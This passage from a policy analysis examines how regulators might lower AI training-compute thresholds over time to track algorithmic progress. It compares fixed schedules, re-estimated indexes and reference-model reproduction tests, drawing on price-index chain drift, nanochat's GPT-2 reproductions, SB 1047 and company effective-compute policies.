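The highest threshold is about three times the lowest after one year and about 210 times the lowest after five. At the highest five-year threshold, 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a developer could still train a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 without crossing it. The lowest, 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, would cover models trained with only about twice the compute of a typical notable model of 2023. If the true halving time is 8 months, a regulator who assumed 5 months would have a threshold 23 times too low after five years, and one who assumed 14 months would have a threshold 9 times too high.

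Even rounding the interval changes the spread, which is about 560x after five years with the unrounded bounds of 4.5 and 14.3 months. With the interval of 2 to 22 months from the later conference paper, the spread exceeds 100 million, and the lowest threshold is under 10^17 FLOP, which a single A100 chip can perform in about five minutes. A legislator can't sensibly commit to a five-year schedule based on such an uncertain estimate.

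### Bias, noise and re-anchoring

On a logarithmic scale, errors that multiply become errors that add. If the true factor in year i is g_i and the regulator uses h_i, the total error after n years is:

ln E(n) = (ln g_1 − ln h_1) + ... + (ln g_n − ln h_n)

How fast this sum grows depends on how the yearly errors are related. When a law sets a single rate, the error is the same every year, so the sum grows in proportion to n. Knowing the confidence interval around the rate doesn't prevent this, because if the true rate is higher than the chosen one, every cut is too small.

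If the regulator makes a new estimate each year and the errors are independent, they partly cancel because some cuts are too large and others too small. Their sum typically grows only with the square root of the number of cuts. The regulator can also re-anchor the threshold, which means setting it from a fresh measurement of its level instead of multiplying the previous value by another factor. Only the error in the latest measurement then remains.

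The table compares a constant 20% error, independent errors that are typically 20%, and a threshold the regulator re-anchors every year with a measurement that is off by a factor of 2.

| Years | Same error every year | Independent yearly errors | Yearly re-anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2x | 1.2x | 2x |
| 5 | 2.5x | 1.5x | 2x |
| 10 | 6.2x | 1.8x | 2x |

In this example, re-anchoring to even a rough measurement of the level is more accurate after four years than continuing to apply a biased rate. But independent errors take more than fourteen years to grow as large as the error from re-anchoring. The case for re-anchoring therefore depends on how much of the error is bias. For algorithmic progress, much of the error is probably bias, because the published methods disagree by much more than 20% and a regulator is likely to keep using the same one.

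Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how such errors grow in practice. They took the historical costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and DNA sequencing, and made forecasts from past dates using only the data available then. For a forecast n years ahead from m past yearly changes, their formula makes the average squared error proportional to:

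n + n²/m

The n²/m term comes from error in estimating the average trend, and the n term comes from shocks, which are real but unpredictable ups and downs in progress. With five past changes, the two terms are equal at five years. At ten years, the trend error contributes twice as much as the shocks.

The shocks accumulate because, in this model, costs don't return to the old trend line after an unusual year. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts built on this assumption were more accurate on average than forecasts from a fitted trend line. If algorithms behave the same way, the error from a year of unusually fast progress will persist under a fixed schedule, even if the schedule's average rate is right. A regulator who measures progress each year can at least include the shock in the next cut.

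Technologies that improved faster were also harder to predict. DNA sequencing, the fastest in the data, got cheaper by about 2.3x a year, and its typical yearly deviation from that trend was a factor of about 2.3. Its cost would have hardly fallen in a moderately bad year and dropped more than fivefold in a moderately good one. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year would be faster than anything in the sample. The comparison is loose because the sample contains costs, not compute requirements, but it gives no reason to expect algorithmic progress to be steady from year to year.

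### Why yearly estimates aren't independent

Errors in a regulator's yearly estimates will cancel much less if the estimates share data. Suppose each estimate uses the latest five years of data. Two consecutive estimates then have four years in common, so one unusual year affects five cuts in a row.

If each estimate is typically off by 20%, five cuts based on independent estimates produce a total error of about 1.5x, and reusing one estimate for all five cuts produces 2.5x. Estimates from overlapping five-year windows produce about 2.1x, assuming that the underlying errors are independent from year to year, which is closer to the result of never updating the estimate.

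The statistician could use shorter windows, but each estimate would then have less data behind it. Ho and colleagues warn that their method gives no reliable information about progress over shorter periods. Their dataset also often included several models from the same paper. Counting all of these as separate evidence could have made the result look too certain, so they kept at most three models per paper, which excluded about 50 more models.

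Successive estimates can also repeat the same error because they share a method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates algorithmic progress at 6x a year using its average slope for capability against compute, but 4x using the slope from Llama 2. If the Llama 2 slope is right and a regulator uses the average one, the threshold will be 7.6 times too low after five annual cuts. Adding each year's new models to the dataset wouldn't correct this, because the slope would stay the same.

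Scher's method has a similar problem. If a model sets a record only because somebody underestimated its compute, the mistake stays in the index until somebody finds it or a later model uses less compute than the mistaken figure.

### Chain drift

An index can also be wrong even when every yearly comparison is reasonable. Economists know this problem from consumer price indexes. A chained index compares each period with the one before and multiplies the results, while a direct index compares the last period with the first. Any difference between the two results is called chain drift.

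*Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, a study from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, explains chain drift with an example from Gregory Kurtzon. Two goods each switch between $1 and $2, with one rising whenever the other falls. Each period, one price doubles and the other halves, so the average price ratio is (2 + 1/2) / 2 = 1.25. An index that uses this average shows 25% inflation every period, although the two goods together always cost $3.

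An index of algorithmic progress could rise every year because of noise alone. Suppose it averages the yearly gains in mathematics and programming, and each year noise doubles the measured compute requirement for one and halves it for the other, with the two swapping the next year. A simple average would show progress of 1.25x a year, and after five years the regulator would have cut the threshold threefold without any real progress. Averaging logarithms solves this particular problem, because a doubling and a halving then cancel.

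Even with a better average, the index can drift when the regulator switches benchmarks. Suppose the compute needed for mathematics falls 10x in the first year and 2x in the next, while the compute needed for programming falls 2x and then 10x. Each falls 20x over the two years. But if the regulator uses a mathematics benchmark in the first year, then switches to a programming benchmark because the mathematics one has become too easy, the chained index shows a fall of 10 × 10 = 100x, and the threshold ends up five times too low. This could easily happen if researchers tend to build new benchmarks for whatever is improving fastest.

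Drift can be large in retail price indices. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025), in *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data*, studied more than 300 million purchases of everyday goods in 178 categories from 2012 to 2019. A monthly chained index showed prices falling by 16% over the period, while an index designed to avoid drift showed them rising by 2.5%. In ten categories the chained index fell by more than 50%, which Fox and colleagues consider implausible.

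Drift is sometimes smaller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics study found that it added only about 0.11% to measured price change in the main US chained index. That index combines broad categories of spending, while Fox and colleagues worked with individual products, many of which soon went off sale. In the last month of their data, only 32% of spending was on products also bought in the first month. Product turnover was the best predictor of drift in the indexes that Fox and colleagues examined most closely.

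An AI index would probably be more like the supermarket data, because researchers keep replacing benchmarks and developers keep replacing models. Some causes of drift in the supermarket data, such as customers stocking up during sales, have no equivalent in AI, so the size of the price errors can't be used to estimate the errors in an AI index.

Comparing every period with every other one avoids drift. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* similarly places all models and benchmarks on one scale. Errors in yearly changes on this scale mostly cancel. If the 2027 level is too low by some factor, the cut for 2027 is too large and the cut for 2028 is too small by the same factor. But the errors cancel only if both cuts use the same figure for 2027, and new data can change the scores of old models. Fox and colleagues describe the same drawback in price indexes, where each new month of data changes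 the published history. Statistical agencies can avoid revisions by joining shorter windows together, but some of the drift then returns.

A regulator can check for drift at modest cost by testing a few recent models directly against the original reference model, on the original tasks. If the chained index shows a 100x gain and the direct comparison shows 20x, at least one of them is wrong. The check gets harder over time, because tasks that once separated good models from bad ones may be too easy for all the new ones.

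### When the true rate changes

So far g has mostly been treated as a constant that the regulator fails to measure, but it can also change. Erben and colleagues note that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. Ho and colleagues estimate that switching to the transformer was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in training compute (95% interval 3.3x to 45.7x). That is nearly two years of progress at the average rate they estimate.

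If a comparable method appeared tomorrow, a threshold on a fixed schedule would immediately be about 7 times too high. The error would stay that size if progress then returned to its old pace. A schedule whose average rate allows for occasional breakthroughs would be too low before each one and too high afterwards.

A lasting change in the pace of algorithmic progress causes a larger error. Suppose a regulator cuts the threshold by 3x a year, which is correct in the first year, but the correct factor then rises by 20% every year. After five years the threshold is 6.2 times too high, an error that would take ten years to build up if each cut were off by a constant 20%. After ten years it is about 3,700 times too high.

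AI systems that help with AI research could cause this kind of acceleration. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI did all of the research. Better AI would speed up the search for further improvements, but each improvement would be harder to find. They think the speedup could plausibly outweigh the growing difficulty, although developers would still need computing power for experiments and time for training runs. They warn that measures based on computing power would quickly become outdated for the leading developers, and recommend monitoring companies' research progress and their most powerful internal models.

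There is now evidence that AI has sped up AI research, though it hasn't taken over all of it yet. The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

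Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress squares the yearly factor, because developers make two years' progress in one. A rate of 3x a year becomes 9x. A regulator who kept cutting the threshold by 3x a year would have it set three times too high after one year and 243 times too high after five.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's evidence because, METR reports, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

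The estimate has also risen quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that it was at least 1.5x in an Anthropic document six weeks earlier, then about 1.7x in another and 1.9x in METR's report. If those figures applied directly to a rate of 3x a year, the yearly factor would rise from 5.2x to 8.1x. Over five years, that revision alone would change the threshold by a factor of nine.

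Anthropic's conclusion depends on which models it considers. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the document accompanying Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, says the model hasn't met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. A law that changed how fast the compute threshold falls whenever a developer declared a doubling would therefore need to specify what the developer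 has to assess.

None of this directly measures g, because METR's figure describes the best models at one company, not catch-up progress. The conversion to g is also very sensitive to the rate of improvement. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods account for about 0.3 units of that. If the total grew 1.9 times as fast and the contribution from compute stayed the same, the contribution from methods would have to grow about 2.7 times as fast. The study's estimate of 6x a year would then become more than 100x. It is hard to believe that training compute requirements are falling that fast, and some of the improvement may instead come from longer reasoning at run time. Other developers may also take a while to learn the methods behind the improvement.

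A regulator therefore has good reason to doubt that an older rate still holds, but not enough evidence to choose a new one. Waiting for statistical confirmation doesn't remove the risk of error. In simulations with moderate noise, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months if all models sped up together. But its false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a regulator responded to a false alarm by raising the rate from 3x to 9x per year, the threshold would be a third of what it should be after one year.

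### Safeguards

The easiest way to keep errors from compounding is for the law to define each new threshold as the original threshold divided by the latest estimate of total progress since the start. Each new estimate then corrects the earlier ones. If the law instead divides the previous threshold by that year's progress factor, past errors stay in the threshold permanently.

Suppose a regulator cuts a threshold of T0 by 3x in each of two years, and better data later show that progress was 4x in both years and again in the third. If the regulator simply divides the current threshold by 4 in the third year, the result is T0/36, which is 1.8 times too high. Correcting for the earlier errors gives the right threshold, T0/64, but requires a third cut of 7.1x instead of 4x. Developers would find such a cut hard to plan for, and the revised estimate could itself be wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics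 publishes a preliminary figure for its chained price index, revises it three times and issues a final one after a year. A regulator could make similar corrections, but only to future thresholds, so that no developer breaks the law retroactively.

If the method behind the index is biased, the revised total will be biased too. Re-anchoring the threshold to the compute now needed to match a reference model removes accumulated bias, chain drift and the effect of missed breakthroughs, but it takes money and staff time and can make the threshold erratic. If one measurement is 1.5x too high and the next is 1.5x too low, the cut between them is 2.25 times too large. Re-anchoring also relies on existing models, so if someone could match the reference model with less compute but hasn't tried, the threshold will be too high.

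A cap on each cut protects developers from a single extreme estimate, such as Scher's early figure of 200x. But it can also create a bias by blocking errors that would otherwise cancel out. Suppose true progress is 3x a year and the estimates are 9x one year and 1x the next. Without a cap, the threshold falls 9x in two years, as it should. With a cap of 4x, it falls only 4x and ends up 2.25 times too high. The regulator can avoid this by carrying the unused part of a cut into the following year. If progress stays above the cap, however, the backlog grows without limit. At 10x a year, a cap of 4x would leave the threshold almost 100 times too high after five years.

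A floor limits the damage from cutting the threshold too fast. In the example with a 5-month halving time, the threshold would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three years. If the regulator stopped there and the true halving time was 8 months, the threshold would be 1.8 times too high after five years, instead of 23 times too low. Once the threshold reaches the floor, however, it has all the problems of a fixed threshold.

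The regulator could also leave a planned schedule unchanged as long as new estimates stay within an agreed band. This prevents small, noisy revisions and makes planning easier. But the band has to apply to the threshold's total error, not to each year's rate. If the schedule is 3x a year and the regulator ignores any estimate up to 4.5x, a true rate of 4.5x would never trigger a correction, and the threshold would be 7.6 times too high after five years. If the band instead allows the threshold itself to be off by a factor of 1.5, the same mistake reaches the limit after one year.

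A minimum period between changes similarly prevents frequent changes due to noise but delays the response to a real breakthrough. The emergency procedures that Erben and colleagues suggest could deal with a sudden gain like the transformer's, provided somebody recognizes it early. They are less suited to a gradual acceleration, because no single month looks like an emergency.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rate before its errors get too large. If a regulator uses a halving time of 8 months and the true one is 5, the threshold is twice as high as it should be after about 13 months. If the true halving time is 14 months, the threshold is half as high as it should be after about 19 months. A regulator who can't accept an error larger than a factor of two would need a new rate every year or so, which takes up legislative time and gives lobbyists another chance to influence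 the rate.

The law also has to specify what happens if legislators miss the date. If the threshold freezes and progress is 3x a year, one year of deadlock leaves it three times too high. If the cuts continue and their rate was too fast, the threshold keeps falling too far. Letting the cuts continue is safer under a ban, where a threshold that is too high does the most harm. A short freeze does less harm under a reporting rule.

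## Should the cuts follow a fixed schedule, a re-estimated index or a reference model?

A legislator who wants the threshold to fall can write the rate of decline into the law, have an office estimate algorithmic progress every year, or have someone test how little compute it now takes to match a named model. The caps, floors and expiry dates described above work with any of these designs. The designs differ in what someone has to measure, how much notice developers get and what happens when progress suddenly speeds up.

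Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds that a regulator updates from thresholds that move automatically under a rule. They think officials should be free to change even an automatic threshold, and should consider whether to do so at least every couple of months. Developers need more time than that to plan, so the examples below assume one cut a year, on 1 January.

### A year under each design

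A fixed schedule needs only a starting threshold and a rate, both set in the statute, so nobody has to collect data or publish an estimate. The legislature can print all future thresholds in an annex.

A fixed schedule is the easiest design for developers to plan around. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer usually plans its computing infrastructure three to twelve months before training, designs the model one to three months before, runs small experiments two to six weeks before, and commits its resources in the last two weeks. Training then takes two to six months. A developer may therefore start planning up to eighteen months before a run ends, and under a fixed schedule it knows the threshold for that whole period.

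A fixed schedule is also hard to delay or manipulate. Companies have no estimate to influence, and an agency under pressure can't postpone a cut. This may matter more than accuracy in a treaty like MIRI's draft, which lets either the United States or China veto a cut. Under a schedule, the cuts would continue during a deadlock, and each government could calculate the threshold without trusting the other's statisticians.

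An index needs data on the training compute, release dates and test scores of recent models. Suppose an office closes its list of models at the end of June and estimates how far the compute needed for a given level of performance fell over the previous year. It publishes a draft in September and a final figure in October. If the figure is 3x, the office divides the threshold by 3 on 1 January. The new threshold applies until the end of December, when its newest data are eighteen months old.

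Developers get about three months' notice, which is enough to change a model's design but often not enough to change an order for chips. The office could also publish a range for later years, but the range would be too wide to help developers much if the office considered any rate between 2x and 10x plausible. A threshold of 10^26 could then end up anywhere from 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 after one cut, and from 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 after two.

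An index adjusts the cuts when progress speeds up or slows down. If progress slows to 1.5x a year, the next cut is only 1.5x, while a fixed schedule would keep cutting at the old rate and cover models less capable than those the rule was meant for. An index can also draw on many models from many companies, so one unusual release has less effect. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation and challenge the result.

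A reference-model test doesn't need a yearly rate at all. The regulator names a model whose abilities it wants to keep in scope. It then fixes the tasks, the pass mark and the conditions, such as whether a team may train on another model's outputs. During the year, teams try to match the reference model with as little training compute as possible, or the regulator looks for released models that already match it. The new threshold is:

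T = T0 × R / C

The new threshold is T0 × R/C, where T0 is the original threshold, C is the compute used to train the reference model, and R is the least compute with which anyone has matched that model. Suppose the original threshold was 10^26 FLOP and the reference model took 8 × 10^25. If a team matches it with 2 × 10^25, the new threshold is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The regulator would publish R with enough evidence for others to check it. It might not want to publish the full recipe, because instructions for matching a dangerous model with little compute would help the developers it is trying to watch. Developers would also find R hard to plan around, because it might stay the same for two years and then fall tenfold when one team succeeds.

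But the reference-model test directly measures what the threshold is meant to track. A regulator defending a cut in court could point to a model that matches the reference model with a tenth of the compute, without having to defend a statistical method. The regulator would also know that the threshold is likely to be too high, because a successful run proves that the compute it used is enough, but failed runs can't prove that less would be too little. Developers could make this error larger by keeping a reproduction that used less compute secret, since publishing it would lower the threshold for their own models.

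### The same five years under all three

Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and algorithmic progress is 3x a year, except in the third year, when a breakthrough makes it 10x. Over five years, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 810. The table compares the threshold that would hold capability constant with the thresholds under three designs: yearly halving, an index that applies the previous year's progress (with a first cut of 3x), and a reference-model test whose result is always 1.5 times too high.

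| Year | True progress | Constant capability | Yearly halving | Index with a one-year lag | Reference-model test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3x | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 10x | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 3x | 3.7 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 5.6 × 10^23 |
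| 5 | 3x | 1.2 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^23 |

After five years, the halving schedule leaves the threshold about 25 times too high. A developer just below the threshold could train a model that would have taken about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP with the original algorithms. The index leaves the threshold 3.3 times too high in the third year, because it cuts by 3x when progress was 10x, but the threshold is correct again from the fourth year. The reference-model test is never off by more than its latest measurement error, which is 1.5x here.

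The example makes the fixed schedule look especially bad, because most of the schedule's error comes from choosing the wrong rate. Halving the threshold each year instead of dividing it by 3 accounts for a factor of 7.6 over five years, and the breakthrough accounts for the other factor of 3.3. Dividing by 3 each year would have kept the threshold correct for two years and left it 3.3 times too high from then on. Dividing by 4 would never have left it more than 1.4 times too high, although in the second year it would have been little more than half the correct level. A legislator couldn't have known in advance to choose 4.

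The example also favors the index by assuming that it measures each year's progress perfectly. But the published methods need several years of data to produce a usable estimate. If the office averaged the last three years on a logarithmic scale, its cut in the fourth year would be about 4.5x instead of 10x. The threshold would be 2.2 times too high that year and 1.5 times too high the next, and would not be correct until the sixth.

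The reference-model test also involves a delay, because after a breakthrough somebody has to apply the new method to the reference model, train the modified model and have the result checked. If the regulator used a year-old result, the threshold would be 3 times too high in an ordinary year and 10 times too high in the third year. The regulator could allow for the delay by dividing the old result by the progress it expects since then. But if it assumed 3x, the threshold would still be 3.3 times too high in the third year, the same as with the index. Old measurement errors still wouldn't carry over, however.

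The choice of rule would determine when, if at all, the breakthrough affected developers. Under the index, a developer who sees a threshold of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in the third year might expect about 1.2 × 10^24 the next year and plan a run of 10^24 to stay below it. The threshold would instead fall to 3.7 × 10^23. Under the reference-model test, a similar tenfold drop would come a year earlier, soon after the breakthrough. Under yearly halving, the developer's plans would be safe, but only because the rule ignores the breakthrough.

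### What it takes to match GPT-2

The best-known public attempts to reproduce a model cheaply concern GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019. One uses nanochat, a small open-source program for training chatbots written by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost about $43,000. Contributors to nanochat compete to train a model that beats GPT-2 in the shortest time on a machine with eight H100 chips. The model must exceed GPT-2's score of 0.256525 on CORE, which combines 22 tests.

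Karpathy had already reproduced the largest GPT-2 in July 2024 with an earlier program, llm.c, but judged that run by a different benchmark. Willison (2025) reported in *nanochat* that the first version of nanochat could slightly outperform GPT-2 after 12 hours on a machine that rented for around $24 an hour. The table uses that price for all the nanochat runs.

| Date | Training run | Chips | Time | Approximate cost |
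|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original | 32 TPU v3 | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100 | 24 hours | $670 |
| October 2025 | nanochat | 8 H100 | 12 hours | $290 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 | 2.02 hours | $48 |

Compute thresholds are set in FLOP, and the FLOP needed to train a model of GPT-2's grade fell much less than the cost did. The documentation for nanochat gives 4 × 10^19 FLOP for such a model, which fits the January run. Eight H100s at full speed could perform about 8.8 × 10^19 FLOP in the run's 3.04 hours, so the documented figure would mean they averaged about 45% of their top speed. Erben and colleagues report that training usually achieves 20% to 60%.

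The compute for the original run is less certain. Google rates a TPU v3 chip at 123 trillion operations per second, so OpenAI's chips could have performed at most 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 168 hours. If OpenAI used its chips as efficiently as nanochat does, the original run took about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, or 27 times as much as the January run. If OpenAI's chips ran at 20% to 60% of their top speed, the original run took 12 to 36 times as much. A 27-fold reduction over seven years is about 1.6x a year.

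The cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell nearly 600-fold between the original run in 2019 and January 2026. In the discussion of nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, a reader worked this out as about 2.5x a year. The computation needed fell only about 27-fold. The rest of the drop in cost came from cheaper computing, which is no reason to lower a threshold. A dollar bought about 22 times as many operations in 2026 as in 2019. Training time fell 55-fold, but about half of that was because the newer machine was twice as fast.

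Even on the same machine, a training run can get shorter without using fewer operations. One record from February 2026 relied partly on 8-bit numbers, which H100s can process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The March record came from better training data, which cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours and probably did reduce the number of operations. To make the comparison with GPT-2 more rigorous, another reader of the nanochat discussion asked for the data mixture, the amount of training text and the loss at each level of compute, all of which a regulator would also need.

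The reductions also came unevenly. llm.c and nanochat ran on the same kind of machine, so training time is a rough guide to their compute. By that measure, llm.c used about 3 × 10^20 FLOP in 2024, only about 3.5 times less than OpenAI had used five years earlier. Over the next eighteen months, the figure fell eightfold, including a fourfold drop in the last three and a half months.

Probably no one discovered a fourfold improvement in training methods between October and January. Karpathy had designed the first version of nanochat to be simple and easy to modify, and contributors had not yet tuned it for this target. If a regulator had relied on the October result, its threshold would have been about four times too high. The 1.5x error in the example above may therefore be optimistic, even for a model that people can reproduce in an afternoon.

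The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that grew out of llm.c, separates the sources of improvement better. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model until its loss on a fixed collection of web text falls to 3.28, about the level of the smallest GPT-2. In May 2024, the starting program took 45 minutes and about 10 billion tokens of training text. By January 2025, the record was about three minutes, with about 0.7 billion tokens. Cheaper chips can't explain any of this speedup because the hardware is fixed. The amount of training text fell about as much as the time did, so most of the gain probably came from using fewer FLOP.

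The speedrun also requires repeated runs, to stop anyone from setting a record by luck. A regulator would need a similar rule. nanochat's March model beat GPT-2's CORE score by less than 0.001, and another run might have fallen short. The speedrun measures loss on web text, which is more precise than a set of tests but a weaker guide to the abilities that a regulator cares about.

### From GPT-2 to a frontier model

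GPT-2 is too small and too weak to set the rate for a frontier threshold. nanochat's documentation compares a model of GPT-2's grade to a kindergartener, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 2.5 million times the compute of the January run. The reduction of 1.6x a year is close to the 1.57x that Patel and Han found in small experiments, but well below most estimates for larger models. It excludes methods that help only in large runs, and CORE doesn't measure the gains from teaching models to reason. If the right rate for a frontier threshold were 3x a year, a threshold lowered by 1.6x a year would be 23 times too high after five years.

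Teams could also make far fewer attempts to reproduce a frontier model. A thousand tries at GPT-2 cost about $50,000. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a single run of 10^26 FLOP costs around $70 million. In the invented example, if computing prices stayed the same, matching the reference model would cost about $23 million at the end of the first year, $8 million after the second and $800,000 after the third. These figures assume that a team already knows the most efficient method and succeeds at the first attempt. A regulator would spend most of the money in the first two years, when a better estimate of progress would be most useful.

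A regulator could pay for the runs by charging developers. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, version of 16 April 2024) would have let a new state office collect fees. The large developers have the money and the expertise, but the regulator couldn't simply ask them to do the runs. Each successful reproduction would lower the threshold for their own models, so they would have reason to want the runs to fail.

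Companies already reproduce one another's capabilities for commercial reasons. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used an eleventh of the compute of an older Alibaba model and outperformed it. Using released models for the test would cost a regulator little, but R would then depend on which models companies chose to release and whether they disclosed their compute. The test would have much the same data problems as Scher's estimate of catch-up progress.

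Reproducing a dangerous reference model would also create a second dangerous model, which somebody would have to keep secure. Under a ban, the regulator would have to authorize the kind of training that the ban prohibits. The reference model for a ban would therefore have to be much less capable than the models that governments fear, and governments would have to assume that compute savings at that level carried over to more capable models.

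A cheaper option is to reproduce several smaller reference models, such as ones trained with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. At the same prices, the largest would cost about $700,000. The results would show whether savings grow or shrink with scale, which a single reference model can't show. The regulator would still have to extrapolate by a factor of 100 to reach 10^26 FLOP, but that is much better than extrapolating from GPT-2.

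For a reporting rule, a yearly index is probably the most practical arrangement, with a reproduction test every two or three years to correct it. The index gives developers regular notice, and the test prevents its errors from building up indefinitely. A fixed schedule suits a ban better, because a deadlock or a late estimate could leave dangerous training legal. The schedule should lower the threshold at a deliberately fast rate and allow extra cuts after a breakthrough.

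### Rules that compare performance directly

A law can also keep its compute threshold fixed and extend the rule to any model that performs as well as one trained at the threshold on a stated date. The 16 April 2024 version of SB 1047 took this approach. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models trained with enough compute that they "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained above that threshold in 2024. Developers would have assessed this with benchmarks commonly used for leading models.

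The date matters because it fixes the algorithms used for comparison. Without it, a court might have compared each model with what 10^26 operations could achieve at the time of the case, and better algorithms would have made no difference to whether a model was covered. In the March version, the words "in 2024" also appeared in the ordinary compute threshold. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), explains that they were left over from earlier drafting. On 8 April, the California Legislature removed them from the compute threshold but kept them in the performance clause.

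The clause amounted to a threshold in effective compute. If algorithms improved by 3x a year from 2024, a typical developer in 2026 would have been covered at about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, the level that a threshold cut at the same rate would have reached. Officials would not have had to estimate that rate, because each developer would have judged its own methods. A company with unusually efficient private techniques therefore could not have avoided the law by using less compute than its competitors.

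The comparison would have been difficult. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that probably no existing model had used more than 10^26 operations, so a developer would probably have had to compare its planned model with one that nobody had trained. The bill didn't name the benchmarks or define "similar", and the popular benchmarks of 2024 would soon have become so easy that they couldn't distinguish between strong models.

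On 5 June, the California Legislature deleted the clause and added the $100 million cost condition. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics had worried the clause might, over time, cover smaller models with similar general capability, even if they did worse on any given benchmark. Supporters of regulation replied that limiting the bill to the largest and best-funded models weakened its original purpose and would make it less durable.

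The critics were right about what the clause would do, because any rule that holds capability constant has to cover smaller models as algorithms improve. The disagreement was about whether a capability that justified regulation in 2024 would still justify it once a small company could afford to train a model that had it. A later amendment in the California Assembly would have let a state office update the definition from 2027, leaving officials to make the adjustment that the original clause made automatically.

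A related proposal, for efficiency-adjustable reporting, was written in response to the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order. Regulators would choose a level of capability they considered risky and estimate the compute needed to reach it with standard methods. Companies would have to report if they used more compute than this or reached the same capability with less. According to the proposal, regulators would find it hard to agree on what counts as a standard method, and would have to revise the estimate as advanced methods became common.

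One objection is that more complicated rules are harder to enforce. Officials can check a reported compute figure using either the chips and running time or the size of the model and the amount of data. Erben and colleagues report that the two results usually agree and differ by at most a factor of 2. Officials have no comparable way to check whether a developer should have "reasonably expected" its model to match a hypothetical one. A prosecutor would have to reconstruct what the developer knew before training and persuade a court that a different forecast was the only reasonable one. If a rule only requires developers of the most powerful current models to report, a simple threshold may be good enough.

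The other objection is that nobody knows a model's performance until after training, which is too late for a ban or any duty that applies before a run. Developers can forecast performance from small experiments in the weeks before training. Erben and colleagues mention that regulators could also ask a developer to predict later test results from early ones, and impose further requirements if the predictions were poor. Heim and Koessler are more sceptical about forecasts of capabilities, because forecasters disagree widely.

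SB 1047's April version partly addressed the same problem by letting a developer claim an exemption before training a model that it expected to be no more capable than one known to be safe. A developer that was honestly mistaken would still have complied with that part of the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and shut the model down until it met the other requirements. That is a reasonable way to treat uncertain forecasts under a reporting rule, but it would not be enough under a ban, because the prohibited model would already exist.

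#### Effective compute in company policies

AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test their models. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's policy from the same year required them after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to test after every sixfold increase. If training compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x, effective compute grows 12x a year. The companies would then test about every three, seven and nine months, respectively.

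This works better inside a company than in law. The company can compare a new model with its own previous one, using the same tests and complete training records. It doesn't have to agree on a measure with its competitors. If its estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.5, it runs a test a little early or late. Each test also sets a new starting point, so errors don't build up. A regulator comparing several companies has none of these advantages, which is why Heim and Koessler considered effective compute most suitable for internal use. They thought better measurement could eventually make it the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, based on an agreed set of benchmarks.

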